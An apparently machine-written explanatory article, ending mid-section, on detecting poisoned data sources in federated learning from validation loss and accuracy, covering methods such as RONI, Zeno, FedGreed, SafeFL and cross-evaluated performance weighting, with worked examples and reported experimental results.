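# Detecting Poisoned Training Sources from Validation Performance, Without Inspecting Their Data

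## Training on data that nobody may inspect

Validation-based poisoning detection looks for corrupted training data without reading the data. Several parties, called sources, supply data for one machine-learning model or train their own models that feed into it. Someone then measures how the resulting model performs on examples kept out of training. A fall in performance after a source contributes suggests that its data, or the model it trained on that data, may be corrupt.

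The method is needed mainly for federated learning, in which several parties train a model together while each keeps its own data. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term for training on mobile phones. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguished training across devices (up to ten billion) from training across organisations (typically 2 to 100).

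### One round with ten hospitals

Suppose ten hospitals want a model that estimates from a chest X-ray how likely a patient is to have pneumonia. Each hospital is a node, meaning a machine or organisation that takes part in the training. A server coordinates the training but holds no X-rays.

The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. At the start of each round, the server sends the current version, called the shared model, to all ten hospitals. Each hospital runs the same training program on its own X-rays. For each batch of images, the program compares the model's estimates with the diagnoses on file and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. The result is a local model. The hospital returns either the local model or the update, which is the difference between the local model and the shared model.

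The server then combines the ten results by a fixed rule, the aggregation. In the version that McMahan and colleagues proposed, the rule is an average weighted by the number of training examples:

w = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (n₁₀/n)·w₁₀

Here w₁ is the first hospital's local model, n₁ is the number of X-rays it trained on, and n is the total across all ten hospitals. If a hospital has 20,000 of 100,000 X-rays, its model gets a fifth of the weight. The average becomes the new shared model, and the next round begins.

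Averaging depends on the models starting from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of models to recognise handwritten digits, each model on its own 600 images. The average of two models performed badly if they had started from different random parameters, but if they had started from the same ones, it did much better on the full set of digits than either model alone.

All ten hospitals can take part in every round, whereas one phone among hundreds of millions may take part once or never. Avent and colleagues concluded that an attacker who controls a single participant may be insignificant among phones but could have an enormous effect among organisations.

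Peer-to-peer learning uses no server. Each hospital trains as before, then exchanges parameters with a few neighbours in a network and averages theirs with its own. There are ten versions of the model at any moment, and they gradually converge if the procedure is well designed. The main consequence for detection is that no central party can check every hospital. A hospital that wants to test what its neighbours send must do so itself, on its own data.

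### Why the data stay closed

Medical records are the standard example. They are spread across many health systems, and Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, names cost, privacy and regulation as the obstacles to combining them. European law puts health data in a special category with stricter rules. Companies have other reasons not to share data, such as commercial confidentiality, and some cannot even pool data between their own offices in different regions. Phone data include everything a person types, including passwords, and the volume alone would make reading it impractical.

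Ordinary quality control doesn't work when nobody may inspect the training data. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (European Union, 2025) describes how an organisation with all the data in one place can check each source for completeness and credibility, compare sources with one another, and examine the whole collection before training starts. In federated learning, nobody can compare one source's records with another's or examine the whole collection.

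Inspecting the updates that the server receives, instead of the data itself, can still reveal the data. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a keyboard that predicts the next word. In common designs, certain parameters change only if the user has typed a certain word, so anyone who sees which entries of a phone's update are nonzero can tell which words its owner typed.

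Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server the sum of the participants' updates but hides the individual ones. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose hospitals A, B and C hold the values 5, 8 and 2, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. A and B agree on a mask of 40, A and C on 17, and B and C on 66.

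- A sends 5 + 40 + 17 = 62.
- B sends 8 − 40 + 66 = 34.
- C sends 2 − 17 − 66 = −81, which wraps around to 19.

Each number looks random by itself. The three add up to 115, which wraps around to 15, and 15 is 5 + 8 + 2. A real update needs such a mask for every parameter. If a hospital drops out midway, its masks no longer cancel, so the full protocol also distributes pieces of the secrets among the participants, and the server can use these pieces to reconstruct the missing masks. The protocol still works if up to a third of the participants drop out. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) reports that the server's computation in Google's production system grew with the square of the number of participants, which in practice limited a group to hundreds of users. Ten hospitals are well within that limit.

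Secure aggregation protects patients' records, but it also hides an attacker's update from the server. According to the survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), the server can inspect local updates only where secure aggregation is absent. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, called the inability to inspect updates a severe security limitation because participants are no longer accountable for what they contribute.

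### Held-out data, loss and accuracy

Developers can still measure the model's behaviour. They usually divide labelled examples into three parts. They use training data to set the parameters. They keep validation data out of training and use them to measure the model while still making decisions, such as whether to accept a hospital's update. They use test data only for the final measurement. They separate validation from test data because a developer who makes many choices using the same validation score will tend to end up with a model that suits those particular examples.

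Accuracy is the share of validation examples that the model gets right. If it classifies 184 of 200 held-out X-rays correctly, its accuracy is 92 per cent. Loss is the average penalty for the model's predictions:

L(w) = (1/m) · [ℓ(y₁, f(x₁, w)) + … + ℓ(yₘ, f(xₘ, w))]

In this formula, m is the number of validation examples, x is an input, y is its correct label, f(x, w) is the prediction of a model with parameters w, and ℓ is the penalty. A simple penalty is the squared difference between label and prediction. For a patient with pneumonia (y = 1), the penalty is 0.01 for an estimate of 0.9 and 0.16 for an estimate of 0.6. If the hospital diagnoses pneumonia whenever the estimate is above 0.5, both estimates lead to the correct diagnosis, so accuracy is the same even though the second penalty is sixteen times larger. Loss can therefore rise when a model's predictions get worse, even if its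 accuracy doesn't change.

The validator, the party that takes the measurement, may be the server, another node or a paid evaluator. Many methods assume that it has a trusted reference set, meaning uncorrupted validation data that represents the task. This is a strong assumption when the data are private. Avent and colleagues observed that backdoor defences often require held-out examples resembling the participants' data, and that a federated server may have no such examples.

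### Kinds of poisoning

Mislabelled data are examples with wrong answers attached. Mislabelling can happen by accident, as when a clerk files a pneumonia X-ray under a healthy patient's name. In label flipping, an attacker mislabels data deliberately. *GShield* (2025) gives the example of a picture of a fish labelled "dog". An attacker can shuffle labels at random, or relabel all examples of one class as another.

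The attacker's aim affects detection more than the technique does. Untargeted poisoning makes a model worse in general. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an early attack in which the attacker sent a spam filter spam full of words from ordinary email. A filter that trains on such messages begins to block legitimate email.

Targeted poisoning changes the model's behaviour only on chosen inputs. In a backdoor, these inputs contain a trigger. In an example from Avent and colleagues, an attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them "bird". The trained model then classifies green cars with the mark as birds and handles other pictures normally. Some backdoors work without an added mark, so the model classifies every green car as a bird.

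A node can also manipulate its local model directly instead of poisoning its data. The attacks in *FedGuard* (2025) include reversing the sign of every parameter in the update and replacing the parameters with random values. Averaging weakens such interference, but *Shielding Collaborative Learning* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes how an attacker can compensate by scaling up its update. Suppose a parameter of the shared model is 2, the attacker wants it to be 3, and nine honest hospitals return values close to 2. If all hospitals have equal weight, the attacker can return 12 from a tenth hospital, which makes the average about (9 × 2 + 12) / 10 = 3.

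Corrupted data alter the update, so every data attack is also an attack on the update. The reverse is probably not true. Avent and colleagues conjectured that manipulating the update directly is the stronger attack, but knew of no formal proof.

Few poisoning attacks have been documented outside the laboratory, since an attacker needs some control over training. NIST lists attacks on Google's Gmail spam filter, the malware service VirusTotal and Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted in less than a day in 2016. All three learned continuously from material that outsiders could submit. Federated learning gives outsiders more control, since each participant runs part of the training.

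### From poison to alarm

Detection by validation score assumes that a poisoned contribution makes the model worse, that the damage worsens the validation score, and that the worse score triggers an alarm. There is good reason to rely on this for untargeted poisoning, which NIST considers usually detectable from standard performance metrics because it degrades them so much. The European Union briefing also reasons in the opposite direction, treating an improvement in the central model after a local model is added as grounds for asserting that the local model came from good data. That goes too far, because each of the three assumptions can fail.

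Poisoned data may not make the model worse. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, cites work in which averaging diluted mislabelled data until the attack had little effect. Validating the shared model would not have exposed the corrupt source. A damaged model may also keep its validation score, most obviously when it contains a backdoor and no validation example contains the trigger. Even a real drop may be too small to act on. With 200 validation images, a drop of one percentage point in accuracy means two more misclassified images, which could happen by chance.

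Even a large, clear drop in validation performance does not show what caused it. A faulty program at one hospital might invert the pixels of every X-ray before training, and the server cannot check for this directly. Similar effects can come from a low-resolution camera, careless labelling, or heterogeneity, meaning legitimate differences between nodes' data, such as when one hospital treats mainly children. Avent and colleagues judged non-malicious failures to be generally less damaging than attacks but potentially more common. If they are right, a bad score is fair evidence that something about a source does not suit the task, but much weaker evidence that anyone intended harm.

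What a validator can learn from a score also depends on what it measures. It can score the shared model after each round. This is compatible with secure aggregation because the server obtains the combined model anyway, and Andreina and colleagues based their verdicts on the shared model for that reason. But if all ten hospitals take part in every round, a sudden drop in the score identifies the round, not the hospital responsible.

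Scoring each local model separately lets a bad result be traced to one hospital, but it requires access to the individual models, which secure aggregation rules out. As a compromise, Zhao and colleagues score averages of a few updates each, so that a bad result can be traced to a small group. Scores for individual models can also be misleading, because a hospital with many rare cases may train a model that does badly on its own but still improves the average.

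The remaining option is to score one contribution by its effect. The validator measures the shared model's loss without hospital G's update, then with it, and subtracts the second loss from the first. A positive difference means G's update helped. This score comes closest to measuring what the ten hospitals care about, the quality of the model they will all use, but it depends on who else took part. If G and H both trained on the same corrupted records, removing only G's update leaves H's damage in the model, so G may look nearly harmless.

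## Scoring a source by its effect on validation loss

The idea of comparing a model with and without one contribution is older than federated learning. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) proposed it as Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. It was a defence for spam filters, which also train on material from outsiders.

### Reject on Negative Impact

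The filter was SpamBayes, an open-source program that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate email. The earlier example of untargeted poisoning, spam full of ordinary words, is a dictionary attack on this kind of filter. In one version of the attack, the filter misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate email when attack emails made up only 1 per cent of its training messages.

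RONI tests one candidate email at a time:

1. Draw 20 training emails and 50 validation emails at random from the existing pool.
2. Train one filter on the 20 emails, and a second on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Count how many more validation emails the second filter gets wrong.
4. Do this five times with new draws, average the results, and reject the candidate if the average damage is large.

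Nelson and colleagues tried this on 120 ordinary spam emails and 105 dictionary-attack emails. Each attack email reduced the number of legitimate emails the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam email reduced it by more than 4.4. Any cut-off between 4.4 and 6.8 catches all 105 attack emails with no false alarms (honest contributions flagged as poisoned).

The effect was so clear partly because the training sets were tiny. One email among 21 is almost 5 per cent of the training data, and the same email would do far less damage to a filter trained on 10,000. Some of the ordinary spam also did a fair amount of harm, so a cut-off at zero would have rejected honest emails. The cut-off therefore needs to be based on how much harm an honest contribution normally does.

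The Berkeley group ran a larger version of this test in 2010. For each candidate, they drew three pairs of training and validation sets, with 100 emails in each set. They also measured the effect of 50 ordinary emails, and rejected a candidate if its effect was more than three standard deviations (a measure of spread) worse than the median of those 50. RONI again rejected every dictionary email, along with 2.8 per cent of legitimate emails and 3.1 per cent of ordinary spam.

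These false alarms had a mixed effect on the filter. Trained without the rejected emails, it classified 95 per cent of legitimate email correctly instead of 97 per cent, but it caught 87 per cent of spam instead of 80. Some honest emails had evidently been making it worse at detecting spam. RONI measures how much data harms the model, so it can reject honest data as well as poisoned data.

RONI largely missed the focused attack, which aims to block one particular message. For example, a contractor might send spam containing the names of a rival, its products and its employees so that a customer's filter blocks the rival's bid. Few validation emails contain those words, so the attack barely changes the score. In the 2010 test, RONI rejected 7 per cent of the attack emails when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the words in the target message, and 25 per cent when the attacker had guessed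 all of them. In the second case, the filter still marked 66 per cent of the target messages as spam and was unsure about another 13 per cent.

RONI also made training take about a hundred times as long, because it trained several filters for every incoming message. A federated server can't even retrain a model with and without a hospital's X-rays, because it doesn't have them. It can only try different combinations of the local models it receives.

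### Two federated versions

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, adapted the method to local models. ("Byzantine" nodes are ones that may behave in any way at all, through malice or malfunction.) For each local model, the server computes two versions of the shared model: A, which includes the local model, and B, which leaves it out. It then measures both on a small validation set and calculates one of two differences:

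error-rate impact = E_A − E_B

loss impact = L_A − L_B

E is the share of validation examples that the model gets wrong, and L is the validation loss. A positive impact means that the local model made the shared model worse. If the loss is 0.52 with hospital G's model and 0.50 without it, G's loss impact is 0.02.

Error-rate rejection removes the c local models with the largest error-rate impact, and loss-based rejection removes the c models with the largest loss impact. The server then aggregates the remaining models. It must choose c in advance, as an upper limit on the number of compromised nodes.

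Fang and colleagues added these defences to three aggregation rules that already offer some protection against manipulation:

- Krum selects the single local model that lies closest to its nearest neighbours, and uses it as the shared model.
- The trimmed mean discards the largest and smallest values of each parameter and averages the others.
- The median takes the middle value of each parameter.

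In the test, 100 nodes trained a simple classifier on the standard MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. The attacker controlled 20 nodes and knew only those nodes' data and models. Those nodes returned local models designed to push the shared model in the opposite direction from honest training. Fang and colleagues designed one attack against Krum and another against the trimmed mean, and tried both on all three rules. The server had 100 validation examples. The table gives the final model's error rate on test data.

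| Aggregation rule | Attack | No defence | Error-rate rejection | Loss-based rejection | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | None | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Krum | Designed for Krum | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Krum | Designed for trimmed mean | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Trimmed mean | None | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Trimmed mean | Designed for Krum | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
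| Trimmed mean | Designed for trimmed mean | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Median | None | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Median | Designed for Krum | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Median | Designed for trimmed mean | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Loss-based rejection undid the attack on the trimmed mean, bringing the error rate from 0.23 back to 0.12. Error-rate rejection only reduced it to 0.21, probably because an error rate measured on 100 examples moves in steps of 0.01, and leaving out one model in 100 may not change any prediction. Many local models then have an impact of exactly zero, so the server cannot rank them. Loss also reflects changes too small to alter a prediction.

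Krum did much worse. Even with loss-based rejection, its error rate under attack was 0.58, compared with 0.14 without an attack. The leave-one-out comparison is probably part of the problem. Krum's shared model is a copy of one local model, and the attacker submits crafted models that are close to one another. If the server leaves out the crafted model that Krum selected, Krum can select another that is almost identical. A and B then have nearly the same loss, and the crafted model appears harmless, as hospital G did earlier when H shared its corrupted records.

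In several cases a defence increased the error rate. Under the attack designed for Krum, the trimmed mean had an error rate of 0.15 without a defence and 0.18 with loss-based rejection. Under the attack designed for the trimmed mean, error-rate rejection raised the median's error rate from 0.19 to 0.25. Fang and colleagues explained that the defences may remove honest local models.

The loss of honest data is probably not the whole explanation, since removing 20 honest models made no visible difference when there was no attack. The attacker's share of the remaining models may matter more. The server always removes 20 models, so it removes one honest model for every compromised one it misses. If it missed all 20 compromised models, the attacker's share would rise from 20 to 25 per cent (20 of the remaining 80).

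### Zeno

*Zeno* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) scores each update separately. The server applies one node's update to the current shared model and checks whether the validation loss falls. A crafted update therefore gets a bad score even if 19 near-copies arrive with it.

In Zeno's setting, nodes send gradients. A gradient lists, for each parameter, how quickly the loss rises as that parameter increases. The server lowers the loss by moving the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction, from x to x − γu, where x is the current set of parameters, u is the gradient and γ is the learning rate, which controls the size of the step. The score of a gradient u is:

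Score(u) = f_r(x) − f_r(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

Here f_r is the average loss on a few validation examples. The first two terms give the fall in loss that the update produces. The last term penalizes large updates, where ‖u‖² is the sum of the squared entries of u and ρ is a small constant. Xie and colleagues included the penalty because a smaller faulty update does less harm and is easier for honest updates to cancel.

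Suppose the validation loss is 2.000, ρ is 0.0005 and three nodes send updates.

| Node | Loss after update | Fall in loss | ‖u‖² | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.960 | 0.040 | 40 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| 2 | 1.970 | 0.030 | 50 | 0.0250 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 2.150 | −0.150 | 45 | 0.0225 | −0.1725 |

The server ranks the m updates by score, discards the b lowest and averages the other m − b. With b = 1, it discards node 3's update and averages the other two. The penalty can change the order. If node 1's update had a squared size of 100, its penalty would be 0.050 and its score −0.010, so it would rank below node 2's update even though node 1's lowers the loss more.

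A high Zeno score is good, whereas a high loss impact in Fang and colleagues' method is bad. Gauntlet also uses the fall in loss from a single update to score contributions to open language-model training.

#### Why a faulty majority need not win

Krum, the trimmed mean and the median compare updates with one another, so they fail if most updates are faulty and similar to one another. Zeno scores each update using validation data, so the score doesn't depend on how many nodes sent similar updates.

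Suppose 12 of 20 nodes are faulty, leaving eight honest ones, and the server keeps the eight highest-scoring updates. A faulty update can enter the top eight only by displacing an honest one with a score no higher than its own. Each update the server keeps therefore does at least as well on the validation examples as the honest update of the same rank. Only one honest node is strictly necessary, provided that b is large enough to cover all the faulty ones.

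#### What the theorem assumes

Xie and colleagues turned this argument into a convergence theorem. It assumes that:

- the validation loss is an unbiased estimate of the true loss, meaning that it is correct on average;
- the server draws new validation examples in each round, after the updates have arrived, so that a faulty node cannot tailor its update to them;
- b is at least q, the number of faulty nodes;
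- the loss function is reasonably smooth, and honest gradients vary only within limits.

Faulty gradients can take any value. If all nodes draw their data from the same distribution, the average squared size of the true gradient after T steps is at most on the order of:

1/√T + (b − q + 1)(m − q)/(m − b)²

A gradient near zero means that small changes to the parameters no longer reduce the loss, so a smaller bound is better. Only the first term shrinks as training continues. The second depends heavily on the choice of b. With 20 nodes, of which 8 are faulty, the second term is 1/12, or about 0.08, if b is also 8. Setting b to 12 as a precaution raises the term to 60/64, or about 0.94, while setting it below 8 would break the theorem's assumption. Choosing b well therefore requires a good estimate of how many nodes are faulty.

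This bound does not include the size of the validation sample, so Xie and colleagues concluded that a single validation example is enough in theory. However, their proof has a gap because it treats the selected updates as independent of the validation sample, although the server uses that sample to select them.

An example with one parameter, x, shows why this matters. Let the loss be 1 + x + x²/2 on half of all examples and 1 − x + x²/2 on the other half. The true loss is the average, 1 + x²/2, and the model is already at the minimum, x = 0. One node is honest, one is faulty, and the learning rate is 0.1. There is no size penalty, which the theorem allows for a loss of this shape.

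The honest node trains on one example and moves x to 0.1 or −0.1. The faulty node sends a gradient of 10, which moves x to −1. If the server's only validation example comes from the first half, the faulty update reduces the loss on it from 1 to 0.5, while the honest update reduces it to 0.905 at best. So the server selects the faulty update, and the true loss rises from 1 to 1.5. The server draws such an example half the time, so the true loss rises by at least 0.25 on average, which exceeds the theorem's one-step limit of about 0.105.

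A larger validation sample reduces the problem because it makes the ranking follow the true loss more closely. Sampling noise therefore matters more than the theorem suggests, even though Zeno only ranks updates and never has to declare any node malicious.

#### When nodes hold different data

Xie and colleagues proved a weaker bound for nodes whose data differ:

1/√T + b/m + b²(m − q)/(m²(m − b))

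Longer training does not remove the last two terms, which are zero only if b is zero. Each node now has data that the others lack, so discarding its update loses that information. With 20 nodes, 12 of them faulty, and b = 12, the two terms are 0.60 and 0.36.

This result also assumes that the validation examples represent every source's data. Xie and colleagues had volunteer computing in mind, where a coordinator holds the whole dataset and gives each volunteer a part of it. A server working with ten hospitals, however, doesn't hold their records and may not know how their patients differ.

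#### Results with flipped labels

The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 20 nodes and only four validation examples per round. Faulty nodes trained on flipped labels, with class 0 replaced by class 9, class 1 by class 8, and so on. Xie and colleagues ran each experiment ten times and compared Zeno with plain averaging, the median and Krum.

With 8 of the 20 nodes faulty, Zeno performed about as well as Krum. With 12 faulty, it did much better than all three alternatives, though it learned more slowly than plain averaging did without faults. The comparison at 12 is somewhat unfair to Krum, which is designed to handle at most 8 faulty nodes in a group of that size. When the nodes held different data, faulty updates were harder to tell from honest ones. Zeno still made reasonable progress, but the other rules did much worse, especially Krum.

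Larger validation samples improved the results only slightly, and even one example per round worked. This is consistent with the one-parameter example above, because flipping labels does not produce updates designed to exploit a noisy score.

Xie and colleagues also tested a more severe fault, in which the faulty nodes all sent the same gradient with its sign reversed. With 12 faulty nodes, only Zeno kept training from diverging. With 8, plain averaging did surprisingly well because the honest gradients cancelled out the faulty ones, which shows that a method can look robust simply because the attack is weak.

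The extra computation was modest. Evaluating the current model and 20 candidates on four examples takes 84 model evaluations per round. Krum requires 190 comparisons between pairs of updates, and Xie and colleagues roughly estimate that one comparison takes about as much computation as one evaluation.

### Working without a fixed number of rejections

Zeno and both defences from Fang and colleagues require the server to decide in advance how many updates to reject. *FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) uses the validation loss to choose that number. The server measures each local model's loss on a trusted reference set and ranks the models from lowest loss to highest. It starts with the best model, averages in the next best, and continues until the loss of the averaged model stops falling.

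Suppose four local models have losses of 0.40, 0.42, 0.45 and 0.90. The average of the first two models has a loss of 0.38, so the server keeps both. Adding the third model reduces the loss to 0.37, so the server keeps that one too. Adding the fourth raises the loss to 0.52, so the server keeps only the first three. In another round, it might keep all four models or only one.

The result is always at least as good on the reference set as the best honest local model. If a malicious model ranks first, it has a lower loss than every honest model, so it probably does little damage. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) also ranks updates by loss on the server's data and, like FedGreed, assumes only that at least one node is honest in each round.

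Kritharakis and colleagues tested FedGreed on three image collections, with different data at each node and up to 80 per cent of the nodes malicious. The malicious nodes either flipped labels or added random noise to their updates. FedGreed outperformed plain averaging, the trimmed mean, the median and two versions of Krum in most scenarios.

FedGreed can exclude any number of nodes, so it depends more on the reference set than Zeno does with a small b. If the reference set contains only adults' X-rays, updates from a children's hospital may never lower the loss, and the server may leave the hospital out of every round. Used as a detector, FedGreed would then give a false alarm even though the server followed the procedure correctly.

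### Validators without real data

All these methods need validation data that resemble the task. A server may not have such data, so recent work has looked for substitutes. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) allows the server's dataset to be small, artificial or different in distribution from the nodes' data. The server trains on this dataset and uses the result to help filter out harmful updates, aiming to leave a majority from honest nodes even if more than half of all nodes are malicious. In *FedIDM* (2026), the server applies each update to the shared model and measures the loss on distilled data, a small artificial set that stands in for real examples.

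In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe how a server can make such a set from the shared model's history. Their method, SafeFL, has three stages.

The server starts by saving the shared model from each of the first 25 or 30 rounds. It has no validation data yet, so it protects these rounds by grouping similar local models and averaging only the largest group.

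Next, it creates 100 artificial examples, starting with arbitrary inputs and labels. It picks a saved model, trains it on these examples for 15 steps, and compares the result with the shared model saved 15 rounds later. It then adjusts the inputs and labels to reduce the difference. After thousands of repetitions, training on the artificial examples changes the model in roughly the same way as training on the nodes' real data did. The examples only have to give honest and malicious models different losses, so they don't have to look like real images.

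Finally, in each later round, the server measures every local model's loss on the artificial set. One version of SafeFL accepts models whose loss is no higher than the median and flags the rest. The other version groups models with similar losses, accepts the largest group and flags every model outside it.

The first stage reintroduces an assumption that Zeno avoids, that malicious nodes are not the largest group. If they are the largest group in the early rounds, the saved models and the artificial examples reflect their data. Dou and colleagues tested SafeFL with at most 40 per cent of nodes malicious, and considered higher proportions unrealistic. They also acknowledged that storing many shared models could expose information about the nodes' data. They suggested that nodes add random noise to their models, but the highest level of noise they reported reduced the accuracy of ordinary federated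 averaging from 0.85 to 0.70.

#### Detection results

The main experiments covered five image collections and six attacks, including backdoors, with 30 per cent of the nodes malicious. Detection accuracy was the share of nodes that the server classified correctly as honest or malicious, averaged over all rounds. The grouping version scored between 0.94 and 1.00 in every case. On CIFAR-10, it kept the shared model's accuracy at 0.81 under an attack designed against the trimmed mean, compared with 0.84 without an attack. With the trimmed mean, accuracy fell to 0.23.

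Under a combined attack, increasing the number of artificial examples from 10 to 150 raised the grouping version's detection accuracy from 0.72 to 0.98.

The results for the median version are not credible because they conflict with its own rule. Dou and colleagues state that it flags half of the nodes in every round, or 50 out of 100. If 30 nodes are malicious, at least 20 of the flags must fall on honest nodes, so detection accuracy cannot exceed 0.80. The table compares this limit with the results reported for CIFAR-10 under the attack designed for the trimmed mean.

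| Malicious nodes out of 100 | Fewest honest nodes flagged | Highest possible accuracy | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Every reported figure is above the limit. The experiments may have used a different rule from the one described, or the results may contain an error. The same study has a second inconsistency. Its published rates of false alarms and misses (malicious nodes the server fails to flag) match the detection accuracy only if the two columns are swapped. The grouping version's results do not break any such limit, but these problems are a reason to treat those results with caution until someone reproduces them.

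#### What a median cut-off implies

A median cut-off flags about half of the sources whether or not any of them is malicious. With ten hospitals, it flags five in every round, even if all ten are honest. If one is malicious and has the highest loss, the cut-off flags it along with four honest hospitals, so only one flag in five is correct.

Repeating the test doesn't necessarily correct this. If the honest hospitals' losses differ only by chance, each hospital will be above the median in about half of the rounds. But a hospital with unusual patients may be above it almost every time, and its record will look like a persistent attacker's.

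Flagging sources by rank may be acceptable if the only aim is to protect the shared model. A flagged hospital loses its influence for one round, and SafeFL lets flagged nodes take part again in the next. Rank is a poor basis for accusing or expelling anyone, because it shows only that one source scored worse than another, and some source always comes last. An alarm needs a cut-off that every source can pass, such as the one in the 2010 spam-filter test, which compared each email's effect with the effects of ordinary emails.

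## Testing each local model on other nodes' held-out data

Most methods in the previous section need the server to have its own validation data. The nodes already have suitable data, and each can keep some of it out of training. If the nodes are hospitals, for example, the server can send hospital A's model to hospitals B, C and D, which test it on their held-out X-rays and return only the scores.

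The X-rays stay where they are, and they come from the kind of patients the shared model will serve. The drawback is that other hospitals, as well as the server, now see A's model, and a local model can reveal information about its training data.

### The cross-evaluation table

Suppose hospitals A, B, C and D each train a model to recognise pneumonia, and every hospital tests all four models. In the table of scores, the entry in row i and column j is the accuracy of hospital i's model on hospital j's validation data. Suppose also that an attacker has poisoned B's model and a clerk has mislabelled 30 per cent of C's validation X-rays. The last two columns summarise each model's scores on the other three hospitals' data.

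| Model | A's data | B's data | C's data | D's data | Mean on others' data | Median on others' data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

B's model does badly on every hospital's data (its row), so the fault is probably in the model. Every model, including C's own, does worse on C's data (its column), so the fault there is probably in the validation data. A server that had only the score of A's model on C's data, 0.67, could not tell whether A or C had the problem.

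C's model has the highest mean, although it is no better than A's or D's. C's faulty labels lower the means of A and D but not that of C, because each hospital's mean excludes its own data. The median avoids this problem because one bad score among three cannot move it far.

The table is harder to interpret if a hospital's training and validation data share a fault, which is likely when both come from the same records. Suppose D's model scores 0.90 on D's own data and 0.70 elsewhere, and the other models score 0.70 on D's data. D may treat mainly children, or it may have mislabelled one disease throughout its records. Either would produce a low row and a low column with a high score where they cross, so the accuracies alone cannot show which is true.

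Filling in the whole table for n nodes takes n(n − 1) model transfers, which is 12 for four nodes, 90 for ten and 9,900 for a hundred. With many nodes, it is only practical to fill in part of the table.

### Performance weighting

Stripelis, Abram and Ambite (2022), in *Performance Weighting for Robust Federated Learning Against Corrupted Sources*, filled in the whole table in every round for ten nodes. Each node set aside 5 per cent of its examples from every class. The server sent each local model to the other nodes, and each of them returned a confusion matrix, which counts how often the model gave each possible answer for each class. The server added up a model's matrices, calculated a score p from the total, and averaged the models:

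w = (p₁/P)·w₁ + (p₂/P)·w₂ + … + (p₁₀/P)·w₁₀

This is ordinary federated averaging, except that each model is weighted by its score instead of its number of training examples. P is the sum of all ten scores. A node with a poor score stays in the training but has less influence.

Stripelis and colleagues compared three scores:

- Micro-accuracy is the share of all validation examples that the model gets right.
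- Macro-accuracy is the average of the model's accuracies on the individual classes.
- The geometric mean multiplies the accuracies on all C classes and takes the C-th root. An accuracy of zero counts as 0.001, so that one failed class doesn't reduce the whole score to zero.

The geometric mean drops much more than macro-accuracy when a model fails a single class. With accuracies of 0.76, 0.84 and 0 on three classes, macro-accuracy is 0.53 but the geometric mean is 0.086.

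#### Shuffled labels

The experiments used the CIFAR-10 photographs and two kinds of corruption. In label shuffling, a corrupted node gave all its images random labels. In label flipping, it labelled its airplanes as birds and left the other nine classes unchanged. Corrupted nodes had wrong labels in both their training and validation data, so they could produce both bad rows and bad columns.

In one set of tests, each of the ten nodes had 5,000 images, and 1, 3, 5, 6 or 8 nodes were corrupt. In the other, the nodes had between 441 and 16,964 images each, and the largest were corrupted first.

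Random validation labels make honest and corrupted models harder to tell apart, but they don't favour the corrupted ones. With ten classes, any model matches about 10 per cent of random labels. Suppose eight of ten nodes have shuffled labels, and an honest model is right on 70 per cent of correctly labelled images while a corrupted model is right on 10 per cent. Across all ten validation sets, the honest model scores 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.22, and the corrupted model scores 0.10. The honest model therefore gets about twice as much weight as the corrupted one, compared with seven times as much if all the validation labels were correct.

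In the experiments, all three scores separated corrupted nodes from honest ones early in training. With five of ten equal-sized nodes corrupted, the geometric mean brought the shared model after about 100 rounds close to the accuracy of training with the five honest nodes alone. When the three largest nodes, with 71 per cent of the images, had shuffled labels, ordinary averaging ended with an accuracy of about 0.25, while the geometric mean again came close to the accuracy of training with only the honest nodes.

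#### Airplanes labelled as birds

Flipped labels were harder to detect. With equal-sized nodes, micro-accuracy gave corrupted and honest nodes about the same weight in every test except the one with eight corrupted nodes.

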